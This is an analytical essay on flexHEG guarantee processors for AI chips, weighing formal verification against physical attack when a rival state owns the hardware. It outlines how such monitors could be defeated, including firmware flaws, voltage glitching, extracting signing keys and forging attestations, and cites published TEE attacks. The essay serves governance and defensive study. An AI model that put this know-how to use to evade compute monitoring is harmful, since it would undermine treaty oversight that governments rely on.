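# How much formal verification adds to AI chip governance against state-level adversaries

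## The monitoring processor, its owner and the ways it can be defeated

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks. These AI chips, or accelerators, are very hard to make. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Governments that want to limit what other governments do with AI can therefore write a treaty around chips, which are physical and can be counted.

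*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such a treaty. The treaty would have to keep declared chips within the rules, bring newly made chips under the same rules, and find hidden chips. Four of the proposals would use on-chip mechanisms to monitor declared chips. However well built, these mechanisms can do nothing about a secret data centre full of unmonitored chips, which only tracking and intelligence work can deal with.

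### The flexHEG design

The best-developed on-chip scheme is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher in AI safety and formal methods, first imagined it as a device free of bugs and immune to tampering. ARIA, a British government research agency, later commissioned a three-part study that sets a lower standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates flexHEG the most comprehensive architecture for checking claims about AI chips, but places the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as on-chip metering and hardware off-switches, at the research stage.

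*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip that shares a sealed box, the secure enclosure, with a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, encrypt that data, and sign reports about what the AI chip has done. If somebody tries to break into the enclosure, its sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and, in some versions, also ruins the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

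The AI chip already contains processors of its own, but a separate guarantee processor is useful mostly because outsiders can inspect it. AI chips are proprietary, complicated and built for speed. A guarantee processor can be small, simple and slow, and its makers can publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. In the technical part of the study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest a processor fast enough to double-check one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power. They would also like to put it on the only path by which data can reach the AI chip, a position they call an interlock. Without an interlock, the guarantee processor has to rely on measurements that the chip's owner might fake.

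The owner, or a group of states, can set the monitoring processor either to report only, which leaves the owner free to run anything, or to enforce rules by blocking forbidden jobs on the AI chip. The rules can change after delivery, but the processor accepts an update only if enough parties on a pre-agreed list have signed it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, compares the device to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. The comparison is good, but it also points to a problem, because people who wind back odometers usually own the car and do it in private.

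### One claim, from the chip to a foreign government

Suppose a state wants to show a rival that it trained a certain model with fewer than X floating-point operations (FLOP). These are the individual sums and multiplications that make up training, and their total is a rough proxy for how capable the model is. Petrie and Aarne sketch how the count would work when thousands of chips share the job.

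1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a fresh session number and sets its counter to zero.
2. As training runs, each processor counts the operations that its own AI chip performs.
3. Whenever one chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced that data. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log and, where both logs list the same chip, keeps the higher figure.
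4. Data from outside the cluster also gets an entry, in the form of a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the data.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the entries and signs a certificate with its private key. The certificate can carry the full log or only the conclusion that the total was below X.
6. The foreign government checks the signature against a table of the devices' public keys. It may have compiled that table itself, by monitoring the factory.

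The separate entries in step 3 prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. With a single running total, chip A would add B's reported total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a cluster of a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

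Step 4 closes a loophole in which an owner could train a model up to the limit, export it, and feed it back in disguised as ordinary training data to reset the count to zero. The processor could require that an auditor has inspected the data behind the hash, or that the data is at least several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

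Strictly, the foreign government has learned only that somebody with access to the right private key signed a certificate. Engineers call a device's signed statement about its own state or activity an attestation, and it can be trusted only as far as the key is secret. To accept the claim about the model, the government also has to believe that the code counted correctly, that the counting rule had no gaps, and that nobody had been inside the enclosure. The certificate also covers only one model. To show that it has trained no larger model on the same chips, the owner would have to account for their full capacity with certified jobs.

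### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Such a proof covers every input the program might receive, whereas testing tries only some of them.

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code does what an abstract description of the kernel says it should. They assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the binary code on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct there.

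Every such proof has three parts. The specification states exactly what the system should do. For a guarantee processor, it might require that no entry in the operation log ever disappears or decreases. The implementation is the program or logical circuit design that must satisfy the specification. The assumptions are what the proof takes as given about the rest of the world.

A formally verified system can still fail if its specification is wrong, because, as the seL4 project warns, formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". It can also fail if the proofs' assumptions don't hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions: that around 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that other devices able to write directly to memory behave well, and that the hardware works properly and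 nobody has tampered with it. The proof of secrecy also doesn't cover leaks through timing. Making sure that people use a system in a way that meets its assumptions is a separate task, according to Heiser's university lecture *Verification and seL4* (2023). It is easy to assume that nobody has tampered with a server in a friendly machine room, but whether that assumption holds is the central question for a chip in a rival state's laboratory.

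Arms-control writers use "verification" to mean establishing whether a state keeps to an agreement. "Compliance checking" is a less confusing name for that, since it is quite different from formal verification. A state can cheat by going around a device whose code has been proved correct, and it can also honour a treaty while its chips run unproved code.

### Six ways to defeat the device

In an appendix on threats, Petrie and Aarne list six classes of attack. A proof about the guarantee processor bears on them very unevenly.

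| Attack | Example | Could a proof about the processor touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the firmware (the processor's built-in software) | An overlong input overwrites nearby memory and lets the owner run other code | Yes. A proof can exclude such flaws from all the code it covers. |
| Misspecified rules | The owner arranges a forbidden job so that the rules class it as permitted | Barely. The code follows the rule as written, gap included. |
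| Physical tampering | The owner images the circuit and resets the operation counter | No. The proof assumes intact hardware. |
| Planted backdoors | A designer or factory adds a hidden weakness | Partly. A proof can expose extra behaviour in the design, but not a change at the factory. |
| Altered cluster wiring | A hidden bridge joins two clusters that the owner declared as separate | Partly. A proof can show that the processor shares readable data only with approved chips, but no proof reveals an undeclared cable. |
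| Stolen authorisation keys | A thief signs a false update | No. A correct processor accepts a correctly signed update. |

A proof of functional correctness shows that code behaves as specified "and nothing more", in the seL4 project's phrase, so a backdoor such as a secret command hidden in the code would make the proof fail. The proof would not detect a weakness in the specification itself, such as a flawed encryption standard, because a program that implemented the standard correctly would still pass. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

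Physical attacks can also defeat code that contains no mistakes. Many devices check the signature on their firmware at startup and refuse to run anything unsigned. In a voltage-glitching attack, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the check. On a chip without protection against glitches, the check can pass when it should fail. A proof about the program would still be valid, but its assumption about the hardware would be false during the glitch.

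Formal verification is still worth having for the parts it covers, because firmware flaws allow the attacks that spread most easily. Once somebody has found a flaw, using it on another chip takes almost no extra time or money, which makes it a fleet-wide attack. Opening enclosures is a per-device attack, so the time and money required grow with the number of chips. Aarne and Petrie think that formal verification suits the guarantee processor's firmware and logical design well, but suits physical defences much less.

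### When the owner is a state

Most hardware security protects owners from outsiders, but a guarantee processor has to withstand attacks by its owner, who can take as long as it likes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

A company that wanted to cheat would have limited means to defeat that hardware. It would have to involve few people, because an employee might talk. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. They expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret operation, and thousands if it no longer cared about secrecy. Its intelligence services already do this kind of work. The state's own companies cannot act as a check on it.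 *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that in the worst case a government and all its domestic companies cheat together.

A state can also build replicas of the monitored equipment and practise attacking them in private, destroying as many as it likes. It can then limit its attacks on the real system to those that have proved reliable. Cankaya considers this a serious complication but not a decisive one, because each attempt would still have to get past every layer of defence.

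Rival powers are unlikely to trust a monitoring processor that only one of them designed, so a state that is subject to the rules may well help design the device. Petrie and Aarne worry that such a state could steer the enclosure towards a design that is vulnerable to one kind of laser attack, or introduce an electrical flaw into the interlock. Keeping the design confidential would not help much because, as Aarne and Petrie observe, the main attackers are the participating states, which will know how the system works.

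How much of this power a state would use depends on whether it minds being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and concludes that a single detection is enough to defeat such an attacker, so the chance of detection matters as much as the strength of the protections. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly, so it can keep trying after repeated failures.

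### What the device is for

The kind of adversary to expect, and the number of chips it has to defeat, depend on the job that the device is doing.

One job of the monitoring processor is to prove past conduct, as in the certificate for the foreign government. Here the state is almost by definition a covert adversary, because if it did not mind an open breach, it could stop sending certificates. To hide a large training run, it would have to falsify the records of many chips. A tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector see later that somebody has opened it, is enough for this purpose.

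Another job is to restrict future use, for instance by blocking training runs above a limit. A state might accept the restriction and renounce the treaty five years later, with the chips still in its data centres. It would then be an overt adversary, and evidence of tampering would not deter it. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects an intrusion as it happens and disables the chip before the attacker can remove the limit. The amount of work still favours the defender, since the state may need to remove the limit from thousands or even millions of chips to gain much.

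The device can also keep a model's weights secret. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could let another run its model on chips the other state owns, with the guarantee processor keeping the weights encrypted whenever they leave the enclosure. The weights would then have to be kept secret from the chips' owner. The copy can't be taken back once it is made, and opening a single device may be enough to make it, so the defender can no longer rely on an attacker having to defeat many chips.

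### The question in dispute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names two likely difficulties for flexHEG: designing and verifying a secure processor, and designing a tamper-proof enclosure. There is disagreement about how much the processor helps without a comparable enclosure. The natural measure is assurance, meaning the cost and risk that the cheapest successful violation would impose on the state. How much assurance does formal verification of the guarantee processor add when its owner is a state with laboratories, intelligence services and all the access it wants?

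Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, is the most optimistic about proof. He holds that defenders eventually win in software, but finds it less clear that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack. A more pessimistic view is that physical attacks limit security no matter what has been proved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) supports this view, warning that sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure could defeat firmware controls. Cankaya would rather not depend on a mutually trusted chip, and would use physical monitoring, random inspection and redundant cross-checks instead.

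## The case for proving the processor correct

Dalrymple's original idea was a device that needed no supervision. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, the chip itself would enforce rules that several governments had agreed on. Since it would have no bugs and nobody could tamper with it, it would never have to report to an authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

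The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) turned this idea into a requirement that nobody have a workable way around the check, even through highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. It predicted that such chips would remove the need for registries, location tracking and human inspections, and expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It argued for preventing violations because punishment might come too late if one led to a catastrophe.

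A device like that has no other safeguard if its own protections fail. A bug in its firmware could go unnoticed for years if no inspector ever visits. The memo doesn't mention formal verification, which is surprising given this risk.

### Why the standard came down

By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, had concluded that early versions could not meet this standard. Some of their reasons have little to do with bugs. A chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many of the safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for a chip to check them. So someone outside the chip has to receive at least some information. States might also see binding rules inside their own chips as violating their sovereignty.

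Another reason is that the original vision needs the rule-checking code, the update mechanism and the physical protection to be essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify that much trust in a technology before it was widely used. They conclude that early versions will need occasional inspections. Inspectors have to know where the chips are, so the registry is needed again.

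Dalrymple also wanted the rules to limit future rules, so that no later update could turn the chips into surveillance tools. This would require a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor". It would also require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update, so its programmers would have to get it right the first time.

Formal verification could justify much more trust in the update mechanism, and it would be most valuable for a bottom layer that nobody can repair. But it could not define what counts as a backdoor, detect malicious intent or show that an enclosure will resist a laser.

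Formal verification has a fairly small role in the flexHEG documents. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the interim report that accompanied the memo, says in a footnote that formal verification "may be useful" for keeping flaws out of the processor. It mentions the method once more, alongside red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system) and bug bounties. For the processor project in their 2025 technical study, Petrie and Aarne ask for an open-source design, red-teaming and an audit, but not a proof.

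Aarne and Petrie give formal verification a larger role. It suits firmware and chip logic, so they think states could check and adapt an existing open design, such as the security chips OpenTitan and Caliptra, but might have to develop the enclosure together from scratch. Nobody in the series makes the full case for proof, but their work provides most of the material for it.

### A flaw that works on every chip

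Suppose a state's engineers find a malformed message that lets them run their own code on the guarantee processor. They can then make it sign a certificate with a false operation count. The signature is genuine, so the foreign government's check succeeds. An inspector finds no sign of tampering, because nobody has opened the enclosure. The same message works on the other hundred thousand chips in the data centre.

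Physical inspection therefore protects poorly against the attack that is easiest to repeat. Petrie and Aarne expect firms under domestic regulation to look for firmware flaws, or buy information about them, partly because a firm caught exploiting one could plausibly claim innocence.

In a well-known 2001 attack, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge extracted secret keys from an IBM 4758, a security processor whose enclosure held the highest US government rating. They exploited a flaw in its software without breaching the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne mention this attack in their discussion of enclosures, but it is better evidence for worrying about software than about enclosures.

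Software flaws could also undermine the treaty itself. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to restrict AI development. Each gets a value of 1 from keeping the agreement. Cheating starts a race, and the agreement is stable as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Here U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is the chance that the state that cheats first wins. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a state that puts its chance of winning above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent.

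A state that cheats by opening chips one at a time gains an advantage slowly, which gives its rival time to react. A firmware flaw could remove the restrictions on all the cheater's chips at once while the rival's chips kept enforcing the rules. If that raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, the left-hand side would be about 1.2 and the agreement would no longer be stable. Aarne and Petrie find such a flaw hard to rule out, and they think the possibility alone may make states less willing to sign.

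Updates are a weaker remedy for flaws in these chips than for flaws in ordinary software. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every major power on the list of approvers has to sign each update. Firmware would expire after a set period, perhaps one month at first and three months later, and chips without a newer version would shut down. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from these controls could refuse to sign anything, and its rivals' chips would stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the old firmware, but that would leave the flaw in place.

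Researchers writing on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, warn that a security flaw in a processor's architecture will be present in every chip that conforms to that architecture, and will quite likely be impossible to fix after deployment.

### A proof that rivals can check for themselves

Publishing the design lets every state look for flaws, but it doesn't oblige any of them to report the ones they find. An intelligence service would place a high value on a flaw that unlocks a rival's AI chips or its own country's. Aarne and Petrie would offer bug bounties, but a bounty would have to compete with that value. A clean audit by a rival's experts is therefore weak evidence that the design is secure, since they might have found a flaw and kept it secret.

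A machine-checked proof reduces this problem because its validity doesn't depend on whether a hostile government, a careless contractor or a computer program wrote it. The proof is a file in which each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a proof checker confirms every step. In Isabelle, the software that Klein and colleagues used for seL4, a small core program does this checking. A suspicious state can examine that core or write its own checker, and then check the proof on its own computers.

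The state's experts still have to read the specification and the list of assumptions. This is much less work than searching the whole implementation for a mistake that somebody may have hidden well, but it is not trivial. The top-level specification of seL4, for example, is about 4,900 lines long.

Rechecking also has to keep pace with updates. If the guarantee processor receives new firmware every three months, a proof that takes years to repair is of little use. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) shows how part of this problem might be solved. The Microkit is a small framework for building systems on seL4. The researchers proved its library correct and verified the translation from a system's description into the access rights that seL4 enforces. Both steps are fully automatic, and the researchers have published everything needed to repeat them.

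The programs that find proofs automatically are often large and complicated, and a bug in one of them could cause it to accept a false claim. States that don't trust each other would want the program to output each proof in a form that a small independent checker can confirm.

### Flaws that somebody planted

Testers have a fair chance of finding an accidental bug, but a planted flaw might respond only to one particular 256-bit number, which no tester would ever try. A proof would still expose it, because the proof covers every possible input.

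This makes sabotage harder for a state that helps design the device, but the state can still look for places that the proof doesn't cover. Petrie and Aarne expect such a state to target complex components that are hard to verify formally. It could also propose a specification with a gap it could exploit, or an assumption it knows is false. The proof still leaves the other states fewer places to check, and most of those are either physical or in a written specification that people can debate.

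The chip's owner also has reason to want the proof. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could hide a kill switch in the device and use it to shut down a rival's AI chips. The state could also make the chips produce occasional errors that slow down research, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. A state is more likely to accept somebody else's processor in its data centres if it can confirm for itself that the code does nothing beyond its specification.

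### How far down a proof can reach

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a security claim to hold. Proving the source code correct still leaves a lot in this base, and each extension of the proof towards the hardware makes it smaller.

| Lowest level that the proof covers | What states no longer have to trust | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol or design | The scheme on paper, such as the rule for merging operation logs | All of the code |
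| Source code | The programmers | The compiler and the processor |
| Binary code | The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions | That the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes |
| Instruction set | The manual's claim that its rules keep programs apart | That the circuit follows the manual |
| Circuit design | The engineers who designed the processor's logic | The physical layout, the factory and the electrical behaviour of the chip |

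In 2026, Beyer, Chien and colleagues pointed out in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* that secure computing systems can contain security bugs even after their high-level models have been formally verified. For example, other researchers had already proved properties of the attestation protocol in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), but those proofs did not rule out mistakes in the firmware.

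Much of the recent work at the lower levels concerns CHERI, a processor design in which every reference to memory carries limits that the hardware enforces. The processor can then block an overlong input from overwriting nearby memory. CHERI could therefore stop many firmware attacks even in unverified code, provided that the processor actually enforces the limits. Arm has built a prototype called Morello, and researchers at Cambridge have worked on proving that its instruction set provides the intended protection.

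Rosemeyer (2025) proved that binary code for two operations, switching between programs and unlocking a sealed memory reference, runs correctly on a verified, cycle-by-cycle model of the processor's logic. To his knowledge, nobody had done this before. Other projects usually reason about C or C++ code, and the best of them reason about assembly code on a model of the instruction set.

Nobody has yet done this for everything a guarantee processor would run. *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) described a project to prove that a small CHERI processor, and then the operating system running on it, are correct, so that buggy or malicious programs could do no harm. In November 2025 the processor was still unfinished. Its design resembles Ibex, the small open-source processor core inside OpenTitan, so the project is closely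 relevant to the sort of chip Aarne and Petrie have in mind.

Even a complete stack of proofs would extend only as far as the circuit design. It would not show that the factory made that circuit, or that the circuit behaves as its model predicts when somebody interferes with its power supply.

### What has happened to verified systems

The seL4 kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, but Klein and colleagues needed around 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years to verify it, including nine on tools and methods that others could reuse. They estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take about six person-years. While proving that the C code matched a more detailed specification, they found 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and other analysis had caught only 16.

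Its developers have still had to deal with problems outside the proof. In 2018, for instance, they added a workaround for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let programs read memory they should not have been able to access.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a more direct test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles with formal methods, and professional attackers tried to break in. In 2015 the attackers had six weeks to break into Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter that used seL4 to separate its programs. They started with control of one part of the onboard computer but could not reach the rest of the system, although attackers had easily broken into the older software.

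The HACMS exercise is good evidence that verified separation can hold against skilled attackers who start inside the system. It is weaker evidence about a state, which could spend years on the problem and would have the hardware in a laboratory. The attackers in the exercise targeted the software and did not try to take the chips apart.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results.

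A guarantee processor would need plenty of connecting code to read performance counters on an unverified AI chip, parse messages from other chips and respond to the sensors in its enclosure. A proof of the counting logic alone would not cover this kind of code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs they reported.

The study by Beyer and colleagues comes closest to examining the firmware that flexHEG would need. It looks at the TDX Module, the core firmware of TDX. TDX keeps virtual machines secret from the operator of the server they run on. The module runs in the processor's most privileged mode, accepts requests from untrusted software and helps produce attestations. Microsoft and Google have both reviewed its security, and Beyer and colleagues wanted to see how much of this laborious work automatic tools could take over.

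They selected 22 of the functions that outsiders can call and turned them into 418 verification tasks. Many of these checked whether a function handles hostile or unexpected input correctly. They first assumed that the hardware could return any value, and added detail only when this assumption caused false alarms. They then ran six leading analysis tools on the unmodified production code.

At least one tool solved 59 percent of the tasks. Half of the tools failed on every task, largely because the firmware uses programming tricks that they could not read. The project took ten to twelve person-months, although it covered only selected functions and properties and did not attempt a full correctness proof like seL4's.

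These results are less discouraging for a processor designed from the start to be proved correct. Its programmers could keep the code small and avoid the tricks that the tools couldn't handle. But Petrie and Aarne also want flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, and the fastest routes they describe are changes to the firmware and software of existing hardware. Proving such a system correct would mean verifying commercial code that wasn't written with proof in mind, the kind Beyer and colleagues studied.

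The cost of a proof looks manageable if there is time for a new design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. A proof on the scale of seL4's would take about as much work again, and that work would cost little compared with the AI chips in one large data centre. Industry also has some experience with formal verification. According to Petrie and Aarne, the security code on the small management processors inside Nvidia's AI chips appears to be formally verified.

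### When the rule itself is wrong

Petrie and Aarne provide a short program that decides whether to accept a firmware update. It goes through the update's signatures, skips any from a signer who is not on the authorised list or has already been counted, and accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures. This program is an ideal target for formal verification because its specification fits in a sentence: accept firmware only if at least k different authorised parties have signed it.

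However, a device could satisfy that sentence and still let its owner reinstall old firmware with a publicly known flaw, because the old version has all the required signatures. Petrie and Aarne address this elsewhere in their design by having the device refuse any version older than the one it has recorded. If the specification left out that requirement, the proof would still succeed.

The weakness in the IBM 4758 lay in the requests its software allowed users to make, so a proof that the code followed IBM's description of those requests could have succeeded without exposing the problem. Exposing it would have required trying to prove that no sequence of permitted requests could reveal a key.

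The rule for counting operations is harder to get right. A chip sends its log along with its data, so work is counted only if it could have influenced data that was sent. Suppose a thousand chips each generate a piece of reasoning to train a model on, and only one piece is useful. If the other 999 chips send nothing, their work may never appear in the log, although the developer needed all thousand attempts to get one good result. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this as a possible exception. Proving the counting code correct would not fix this, because the code would already be following the rule.

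A chip that sends its log before its data might also perform more operations in between and slip the results into the data. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the reported operation count and stopping the transmission if the chip exceeds the total. A proof would be very useful for this sort of rule, because the condition is precise but easy to get wrong when many things happen at once.

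For other rules, it is unclear what engineers would prove. One suggestion is for the processor to use a classifier that recognises forbidden training from general signs such as power use and communication patterns. A state that no longer minded being caught could keep adjusting its training job until the classifier let it through. Another suggestion is to have a language model review the logs. Engineers could prove that the device runs the model faithfully and acts on its verdict, but they could not prove the verdict correct, because they have no specification of a correct verdict.

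Formal verification therefore contributes most to the device's basic functions, such as handling keys, checking signatures, keeping logs and refusing old firmware. The rules for these functions are also likely to stay the same when the policy changes. The policy itself will need other kinds of scrutiny as long as people can't state exactly what they want to forbid, particularly if it concerns dangerous capabilities or safe training methods.

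### What AI does to the cost of flaws and proofs

AI has made it much cheaper to look for software flaws. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and models have improved considerably since then. The contest did not cover the firmware of a security chip, which has less code to search but is harder to test because of the hardware. Still, a state would pay far more than $152 for a flaw that worked on all its chips.

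There is no similar price for a proof of systems software, so it is hard to say which cost is falling faster. AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects every mistake, so the model can try again and nobody has to trust it. If an AI system could write most of the 200,000 lines of proof behind a kernel like seL4, the largest expense in the traditional method would fall sharply.

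The work Beyer and colleagues did by hand would be harder to delegate. They had to model the hardware, decide which states of the system were possible and derive the right properties from Intel's documentation. An AI system can draft all of this, but no checker can test whether the draft captures what the governments meant to agree on. Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems designing new methods for checking claims about AI training, while other AI systems, given at least as much computing power, look for faults in those methods. Rival governments would presumably each want to use their own AI systems.

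The long life of AI chips strengthens the case for proof. A chip installed in 2027 may still be running in 2032, when its owner will have much better tools for finding flaws. If the designers relied on testing, they have shown only that they found no remaining flaws with the tools of 2027. A valid proof rules out the flaws it covers, however good the tools become. But better tools will help an attacker look for flaws in the code and assumptions that the proof does not cover.

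## The case that physical attack sets the limit

The case for a physical limit accepts that formal verification can close off attacks on the guarantee processor's code. It holds that a state would then attack something else. The argument has three premises:

1. Every proof about the processor assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled and keeps its keys secret.
2. The owner holds the device and can practise on copies.
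3. A state can break those assumptions at a price it is willing to pay.

If all this is true, the physical attack can defeat the device, and no proof about its code can prevent it. Once every software attack takes more resources than the physical one, further proof adds nothing, because the state will choose the physical attack. On this view, formal verification mainly removes attacks that need few resources.

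Because proofs depend on hardware, there is some limit to what formal verification can add. Most of the disagreement is about how much physical attacks would cost a state, which determines whether that limit is low enough to matter.

### What a proof takes from the hardware

The proofs about the seL4 kernel assume that the hardware is intact and that the processor stays within its normal operating conditions. The seL4 project gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply. An attacker with the chip on a laboratory bench can choose its operating conditions and deliberately cause similar errors.

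The proof that seL4 keeps secrets assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the project says, "We know this not to be the case". Besides timing, the proof leaves out the information that a real chip reveals through its power use, its electromagnetic emissions and the signals on its wires.

According to the seL4 project, a proof will always depend on some assumptions about the physical world that people have to check by other means, however far down engineers extend it. The first premise is hard to dispute in this general form.

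### Two ways for the assumptions to fail

An attacker can cause errors in the circuit or read out the device's private key. The difference between these attacks is clearest for a proof that only signed firmware runs.

In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) of Nvidia say that the "root of trust" in the company's AI chips, the part on which all the chip's other security depends, rests on "immutability and formal verification". They say that the root of trust and a signature check at startup together ensure that the chip "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware".

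A proof of this claim for a guarantee processor might go as follows. The last two lines extend it to the certificates the processor signs.

| Line | Basis | If the circuit errs | If somebody reads out the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The startup code accepts firmware only if the signature is valid. | Proof | Holds | Holds |
| 2. The startup code never launches firmware it has not accepted. | Proof | Holds | Holds |
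| 3. Nobody can forge the approvers' signatures. | Assumption | Holds | Holds |
| 4. The processor carries out every instruction as its manual describes. | Assumption | **Fails** | Holds |
| 5. Only signed firmware runs. | Lines 1 to 4 | No longer follows | Holds |
| 6. Only this device can use its private key. | Assumption | Holds | **Fails** |
| 7. Any certificate with the device's signature came from signed firmware. | Lines 5 and 6 | No longer follows | No longer follows |

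A voltage glitch, for example, makes line 4 false for an instant. Lines 1 and 2 describe only the code, so they remain true.

If a state extracts a device's signing key, the device can keep running signed firmware exactly as proved. But the state can now forge certificates on an ordinary computer, and nothing in them distinguishes them from genuine ones.

### An owner with time to practise

Makers of secure hardware often keep their defences confidential. Petrie and Aarne think this is because hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. A guarantee processor has to give up some of this secrecy, since rival states can't recheck a proof about a design they haven't seen. Publishing the design would make a physical attack somewhat easier, because it would help the owner build copies to practise on.

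A copy from another factory may not respond to interference in quite the same way, so a state would also want to practise on genuine devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each AI chip should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any chip that misses one. This would limit how many genuine devices a state could secretly take to a laboratory.

It would not reduce the number to zero, because AI hardware often breaks down. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. A state could probably pass off a few missing devices as ordinary failures.

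### What physical attacks cost in 2025

The best public evidence on cost comes from trusted execution environments, such as Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. These are protected areas in commercial processors that sign attestations much as a guarantee processor would.

Academic researchers announced three physical attacks on these products in autumn 2025:

- In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive information from protected Intel and AMD servers with a module costing less than 50 euros.
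- In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University forged SGX attestations that passed verification, for under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.
- Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from newer Intel servers that had the highest trust rating, also for under $1,000.

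Earlier work estimated that comparable equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and say that hobbyists could do the same. According to the forum post, their attack takes about 15 minutes.

Researchers with a stolen key could sign any attestation they liked. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software without any protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A treaty would have to prevent this kind of fraud, in which a valid report describes one machine while the work happens on another.

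Proofs about attestation protocols normally assume that the signing key is secret, so the theft of a key doesn't show that the earlier proofs about TDX's protocol contain a mistake.

The manufacturers can't easily repair the weakness either. Intel has indicated that no update to the processor's built-in code can change how it encrypts memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. KU Leuven likewise places the fault in the hardware architecture, whereas software fixes were enough for BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024. The team also warns that Battering RAM can be carried out without leaving a trace.

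### What the manufacturers exclude

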